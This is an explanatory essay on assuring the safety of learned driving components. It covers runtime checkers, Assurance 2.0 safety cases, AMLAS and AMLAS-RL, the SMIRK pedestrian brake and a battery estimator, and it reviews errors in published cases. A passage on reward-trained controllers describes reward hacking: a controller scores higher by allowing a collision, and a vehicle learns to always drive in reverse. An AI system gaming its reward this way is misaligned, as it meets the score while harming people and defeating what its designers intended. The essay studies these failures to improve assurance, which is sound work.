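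One example is a monitor that uses lidar in snow. If it intervenes only when at least 10% of the points come from nearby, it can miss a motorcycle that accounts for fewer. If the threshold is lower, snowflakes will stop the vehicle. A program that tells snow from motorcycles could solve both problems, but it may be too complicated to verify. Automatic emergency braking is not sensitive enough, because it often brakes too late to prevent a collision. RSS can be both tolerant and sensitive, but only with the vehicle's full perception system, which nobody can verify.

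One proposed design leaves the difficult part, choosing the evidence that the road is clear, to the learned system. Before the vehicle continues, its main controller has to submit a certificate containing lidar readings that show a clear road, and the monitor only checks this certificate. For the braking vehicle at 15 m/s, the readings would have to reach at least 21.75 m ahead and cover the whole cross-section of its path. At one reading per 25 cm square, a path 3 m wide and 1.5 m high needs 72 readings. In snow, the controller can pick readings from beams that passed between the flakes, but it cannot invent readings, because the lidar signs its data electronically.

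Checking 72 readings is much easier than interpreting a scene in a snowstorm. Jackson and colleagues report a formal verification and a test on a model race car. The certificate they verified covers only obstacle detection with lidar. They also describe a certificate for lane following, but had not yet verified it.

Some developers of end-to-end systems object to hand-written rules altogether. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) calls it impractical to write rules for every situation, because their number is practically unlimited. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gives a similar reason for abandoning the company's modular design, saying that "codifying human values was really difficult".

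This is a good argument against programming the whole driver, but a weaker one against a checker. Driving well involves handling junctions, roadworks and other people's mistakes, but to avoid hitting a stationary obstacle, a vehicle needs only its speed and the distance to it, whatever the obstacle is and however it got there. The keynote *Edge Cases and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) similarly suggests that a deterministic checker might make planning safe, but that learned perception will probably be the harder problem.

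Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that relying on single end-to-end systems introduces risks. His company sells the alternative, so he has a commercial interest in this view. But the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) also expects practical systems to need a runtime limit or monitor on the learned planner, because most published work reports better benchmark results rather than guarantees.

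A simple checker therefore seems adequate for a few physical constraints, at speeds its sensors can support, but it is not adequate for everything safe driving requires. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) tries to relax the "closed world assumption" of Simplex, which is roughly that designers can say in advance what the system will encounter. On open roads, what an object is can matter as much as where it is. A lidar can establish that something the size of a bus is 20 m ahead in the next lane, but the checker also has to know whether it is a school bus with its stop arm out, which requires a learned classifier.

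## Assembling a safety case for a learned component

Developers combine a proof, driving tests and a separate lidar brake in a safety case because none of them alone can establish that the vehicle will brake in time. ISO/PAS 8800 leaves the developers of each project to decide how to make the argument.

### Claims, side claims and defeaters

One current way to write the argument is Assurance 2.0, a framework by Bloomfield and Rushby. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a driving system. The case starts with a broad claim, and each step replaces a claim with others that are easier to check. The lowest claims rest directly on evidence, such as a proof or a test report.

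For the braking vehicle, the broad claim is that it is acceptably safe when it approaches a stationary obstacle. The developers first make this more concrete: within the operational design domain, the vehicle never brakes too late. They then substitute the constraint h ≥ 0 and divide it into three sub-claims:

- The measured gap is always within 1 m of the true gap.
- The controller commands full braking whenever the measured gap is at most v²/12 + 0.2v + 1.
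- The brakes deliver 6 m/s² within the assumed delay.

If all three are true, h stays at or above zero, as in the earlier proof with a perception contract.

A side claim justifies a step in the argument. For example, it might state that these three sub-claims cover everything that could make the vehicle brake too late. A defeater is a reason a claim or step might be wrong. "The road may be wet" is a defeater for the third sub-claim. If the brakes deliver only 4 m/s² on a wet road, a vehicle at 15 m/s needs 28 m to stop instead of 18.75 m. The developers can refute the defeater, change the design, exclude wet roads from the operational design domain, or accept and record the remaining risk.

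### The six stages of AMLAS

Assurance 2.0 gives the form of an argument but doesn't specify what evidence a trained network needs. The University of York's guidance AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) from 2021 does. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, describe its six stages, which together produce 34 documents, data sets and other items. The examples for version B are additions:

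| Stage | What developers must deliver | Example for version B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the learned component | Never brake too late for a stationary obstacle |
| 2. Requirements | The same requirements in a form that can be tested on the network, and a review of them | Miss at most 1 in 1,000 obstacles within 40 m |
| 3. Data | Data requirements with reasons, and separate data for development, internal tests and verification | Recordings of obstacles in fog, at dusk and in low sun |
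| 4. Learning | The trained network, a log of design decisions and internal test results | The network and its miss rate on the internal test data |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that had no influence on training | The miss rate on recordings the developers never used |
| 6. Deployment | Tests of the whole system and a log of erroneous outputs | Stopping distances in the vehicle, including brake delay |

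At the end of each stage, the developers write an argument that what they produced in it is adequate. They can return to an earlier stage if a later one reveals a problem. AMLAS assumes that the engineers have already derived the right safety requirements for the vehicle, so it does not help if they have overlooked a hazard. The second stage depends heavily on judgement, because someone has to decide that a miss rate of one in 1,000 is close enough to "never".

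### Controllers trained by reward

A controller trained by reward has no fixed data set, because its own commands determine which situations it encounters. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, an adaptation of AMLAS for such controllers. In the third stage, the developers write a training plan and an internal test plan instead of collecting data. A separate team writes a verification plan, which the developers do not see. Any simulator must meet the requirements that would otherwise apply to the data, such as accuracy and coverage of the operating environment. The safety requirements describe whole sequences of behaviour, because it is often impossible to call a single command safe or unsafe on its own.

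Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal. It must get there before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones, and collide with an obstacle in at most 10% of missions. During training, the vehicle earns points for getting closer to the goal. It is meant to lose 0.1 points for each time step in an unsafe zone and 10 points for a collision.

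During training, the reward replaces the requirements, but a higher reward does not guarantee that they are met. Suppose a vehicle must spend no more than 20 steps per mission in unsafe zones and loses 0.1 points for each step there. A vehicle that spends 15 steps in the zones on every mission meets the limit and loses 1.5 points each time. Another vehicle avoids the zones on half its missions and spends 28 steps in them on the other half, so it breaks the limit half the time but loses only 1.4 points on average. If the two are otherwise equal, training favours the second vehicle. Some training methods separate the penalty from the reward and keep its expected total below a limit, but that total is still an average. The second vehicle averages 14 steps, so it would meet a limit of 20.

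The same problem can affect a braking controller. Suppose its reward function deducts 1,000 points for a collision and 1 for a needless stop. If preventing one more collision required 2,000 more needless stops, the controller would score higher by allowing the collision. A controller can also get a high reward through behaviour nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. Imrie and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that learns to always drive in reverse, which could endanger its cargo.

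They therefore want the verification team to test the requirements themselves and not rely on the reward. Their team ran 500 missions with random starting positions and 250 that began close to the obstacle:

| Requirement | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in at least 60% of missions | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend at most 20 steps in unsafe zones | 15.5 on average | 23.5 on average |
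| Collide in at most 10% of missions | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle failed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle, and Imrie and colleagues recommend returning to the third stage. The results for random starts are also weaker than they look. The 95% interval for the success rate is about 56% to 65%, so the true rate could easily be below 60%. An average of 15.5 steps doesn't show that no mission exceeded 20.

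The team also used a model checker, a program that calculates the probability of each outcome from a simplified model of the vehicle. It gave a success rate of 60.4%. Although model checking is a formal method, the team had estimated the model's probabilities from 5,000 trial missions, so this result is as statistical as the other test results.

### SMIRK, a pedestrian brake with a public safety case

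SMIRK is an emergency braking system that stops for pedestrians and exists only in a driving simulator. Borg and colleagues published its code, its data and a complete AMLAS safety case for its learned component. A radar detects an object and calculates the time to contact. If that time is less than 4 s, a network with about 7.5 million weights decides whether the camera image contains a pedestrian. An autoencoder, trained to rebuild images like those in the training data, then rejects objects that it rebuilds badly. The operational design domain is deliberately easy: single-lane country roads in clear daylight, speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

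The hazard analysis identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking for something else. Either can be fatal. A driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but has no chance to counteract needless braking. The paper gives no ASIL for either hazard. It sets numerical requirements on the network, including these:

| Requirement (within 80 m unless stated) | Network alone | With autoencoder |
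|---|---|---|
| Detect pedestrians in at least 93% of images | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Miss pedestrians in at most 7% of images within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| At most 0.1% false detections per image | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Two or more misses in at most 1% of five-image sequences | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The results come from engineers who had no part in developing the network. They used 208,884 images, mostly of a simulated businesswoman, child and construction worker, none of whom appeared in the training data.

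The autoencoder solved false detections but caused many more misses. With it, SMIRK fails the requirement on five-image sequences. Borg and colleagues report a pass because their results table uses a limit of 3%, although their requirement allows only 1%. This requirement matters for safety because scattered misses are fairly harmless at ten images per second, but a vehicle at 15 m/s travels more than 10 m during seven misses in a row.

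Adding the autoencoder raised the number of images in which SMIRK missed the construction worker from 54 to 2,600, and all the additional misses were within 50 m. Each person appears in about 29,000 images at that range, so the miss rate for the worker was roughly 9%, above the 7% allowed overall. The autoencoder probably treated work clothes as unfamiliar because the training data contained only people in ordinary or business clothes. Borg and colleagues checked the requirements separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, but not for the worker.

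The complete braking system, SMIRK, was also tested in 25 scenarios with pedestrians, chosen from 2,430 possible combinations of conditions so that every pair of conditions appeared at least once. SMIRK braked in all 25, including four with the construction worker, and prevented 23 collisions. In one of the other two scenarios, the car was travelling at 16 m/s when a pedestrian ran towards it from 20 m away. It hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s, so the brakes can hardly have acted. The test still counted as passed because SMIRK only had to start braking.

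SMIRK never braked for the spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids in the system tests. This is weak evidence that it would not brake for a deer or a plastic bag, and Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated data contain little variety apart from pedestrians. They also switched off the autoencoder for objects closer than 10 m, where it was unreliable.

The argument relies on judgement most clearly in its 93% requirement. Borg and colleagues took this number from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked that it was workable for SMIRK, but did not derive it from an acceptable number of injuries. Even perfect test results could therefore show only that the network meets a target whose connection to safety is uncertain.

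### A battery estimator behind a monitor

*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* examines a network that estimates a car's battery charge from 300 successive readings of voltage, current and temperature. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment. A conventional monitor checks voltage and temperature and can block the network's estimate.

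The paper gives no ASIL and does not say how accurate the network must be. It takes the sensor failures listed in ISO 26262, such as a signal that stays at one value, and assigns each to the monitor or the network. Among other things, the network must detect abnormal behaviour during operation and respond properly to inputs outside the valid range.

For evidence, the researchers forced single bits of the input numbers to 0 or 1 and compared the estimates with those from correct inputs. Because the inputs were scaled to lie between 0 and 1, a range check would catch a forced 1 that turns 0.9 into 1.8, but it would miss a forced 0 that turns 0.9 into nearly zero. Voltage faults caused the largest errors in the estimate. Temperature faults caused the smallest, even though forcing bits to 0 distorted the temperature data the most. Engineers therefore cannot tell how dangerous an input error is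 from its size alone.

The researchers conclude that the monitor must detect such faults, but they leave testing the monitor to future work. That is a serious gap, especially if the monitor reads the same faulty voltage signal as the network. The training data are also weak, because they consist of six discharge cycles, while the most dangerous failure occurs during charging. The researchers believe their results are also illustrative for charging, but an assessor would have to accept this without a test.

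### A template for an end-to-end driver

Chen and colleagues, one of whom works at the British company Wayve, applied their framework to Wayve's end-to-end system AV2.0. They divide the safety case into requirements, testing and operation, and divide these further into 15 steps, such as test planning. For each step, they consider the people, tools, methods, documents and organisation involved, and how to measure the quality of each, which gives at least 150 parts.

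One sub-claim is that the people responsible for test planning are suitable. The evidence is their CVs and a report that checks them against criteria for qualifications and experience. Most of the other published evidence also pairs documents with reports on them, such as requirement documents with review reports and monitoring procedures with audit reports. The paper gives no integrity level for AV2.0, no limit on the network's errors and no test results. The published worksheets have no column for defeaters, although defeaters are one of the main additions in Assurance 2.0.

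The framework is useful for finding missing work, but the published part omits the hardest step, which is showing that the vehicle brakes in time. An assessor would have to infer this from qualified staff and audited documents. Conventional standards rely on a similar inference, but decades of experience support it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are qualitative and not sufficient for complex evidence.

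### A case for the braking controller

For the braking controller, a case should state what kind of support each claim has. Suppose the developers of version B add a conventionally verified brake that detects obstacles with lidar:

| Claim | Version A | Version B with lidar brake |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard analysis is complete | Expert judgement | Expert judgement |
| The brakes deliver 6 m/s² on all permitted roads | Statistics from brake tests | Statistics from brake tests |
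| The inputs are adequate | Statistics: the measured gap is within 1 m | Expert judgement: the test recordings represent the roads |
| The network brakes in time | Proof for every permitted gap and speed | Statistics for conditions like those in the test |
| The vehicle stops if the network fails | Not claimed | Enforcement, for obstacles tall enough for the lidar |
| The network and the lidar brake fail independently | Not claimed | Expert judgement, supported by tests |

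In version A, most of the remaining doubt is about the sensors and brakes, which engineers can examine with conventional methods. If they retrain the network, they can rerun the verifier and keep the rest of the case, whereas in version B they would have to repeat the network tests.

Writing out version B's case also shows where its evidence is weak. Suppose the network handles 3,000 test obstacles without a miss, which limits its miss rate to about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. If the lidar brake also misses at most 1 in 1,000 tall obstacles and the two fail independently, both will miss at most about one tall obstacle in a million. But if 5% of obstacles are too low for the lidar, the vehicle depends on the network alone for these. Only 150 of the 3,000 test obstacles were low, and 150 successes limit the miss rate to only about 1 in 50. Low obstacles could therefore cause up to 1,000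 misses per million obstacles, compared with about one for tall obstacles. The developers should use their next test days on low obstacles, since improving the lidar brake for tall ones would hardly change the total.

### The dispute over safety cases

Supporters of safety cases say that an explicit argument exposes this kind of gap. A checklist might cover whether the developers have tested the network, whether the result meets the target, and whether there is an independent brake. The developers of version B could truthfully tick all three items. The gap becomes visible only when someone writes down which obstacles each piece of evidence covers.

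Critics reply that a well-drawn argument can still be wrong. Chen and colleagues cite a 2020 paper by Nancy Leveson of MIT on the limits of Goal Structuring Notation, a common way to draw safety cases. The notation describes the structure of an argument but gives little guidance on whether the evidence is sufficient. Developers sometimes draw the diagram to document decisions they have already made. This encourages confirmation bias, because they have a strong reason to look for evidence for those decisions and overlook evidence against them.

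The published cases suggest that reviewers can miss mistakes. Reviewers from the partner organisations formally inspected SMIRK's requirements and data specification, and a separate team tested the network. The preprint still uses the wrong limit for five-image sequences and does not mention the high miss rate for the construction worker. The AMLAS-RL paper also contains errors. Its printed reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, which gives the vehicle 10 points for a collision. The printed formulas for the model checker confuse reaching the goal with hitting the obstacle, so they require a collision in at least 60% of missions. The vehicle's test results suggest that these are printing errors and that the researchers trained and checked it with the correct formulas.

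Finding the errors in these two papers required only comparing two formulas or two tables. An overlooked hazard is much harder to find because no document mentions it. Two papers are too few to show how often assessors miss flaws, and the assessor of a real vehicle may have more time than the reviewer of a research paper.

Reviewers can use a method called capture-recapture, as Borg and colleagues did in their inspections, to estimate how many flaws they have missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 flaws, another finds 15, and 10 of the flaws appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's flaws, so probably found about half of all flaws, which suggests a total of 30. Together they have found 25, leaving about 5. The estimate is too low if the reviewers tend to overlook the same things. For example, if neither thinks of polished tankers, that hazard will not affect the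 estimate.

Supporters can point out that outsiders can find SMIRK's errors only because its safety case is so explicit. A certificate saying that SMIRK had passed would have hidden them. This is a good reason to publish safety cases, or at least show them to outsiders, but also not to accept the developers' own conclusion. Concerns about liability can make publication difficult. SMIRK's industrial partners were so concerned that the project largely removed the record of which partner had contributed what, so an assessor who wants to question a judgement has trouble finding out who made it.

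Another criticism is that safety cases replace measurable criteria with confidence. Assurance 2.0 aims for "indefeasible confidence", meaning that no credible new information would change the conclusion. It is hard to see how anyone could reach this for version B on public roads, where the next unfamiliar obstacle might change the conclusion. Confidence is also hard to interpret in a large case. If an assessor is 99% sure of each of 150 sub-claims, and the doubts are independent, the probability that all 150 are true is 22%. Some sub-claims could be false without making the vehicle dangerous, but the assessor would have to work out which ones. Nobody can check afterwards whether the 99% figure was right, either.

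A limit of 1% on five-image sequences can be checked, and SMIRK exceeded it. Developers should therefore set such limits before testing and report every result against them. They also need to argue that the limits are adequate. SMIRK's 93% figure can be measured, but there is still no explanation of why 93% should be enough. Borg and colleagues cite work by Willers and colleagues arguing that accuracy scores alone cannot determine whether a system is safe.

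Assurance 2.0 asks developers to search for defeaters to counter confirmation bias. The search is likely to work better if the people doing it did not build the system. In the AMLAS-RL example, the developers tested the vehicle only from random starting positions and found that it met its requirements. The verification team chose to start some missions next to the obstacle and found two failures.
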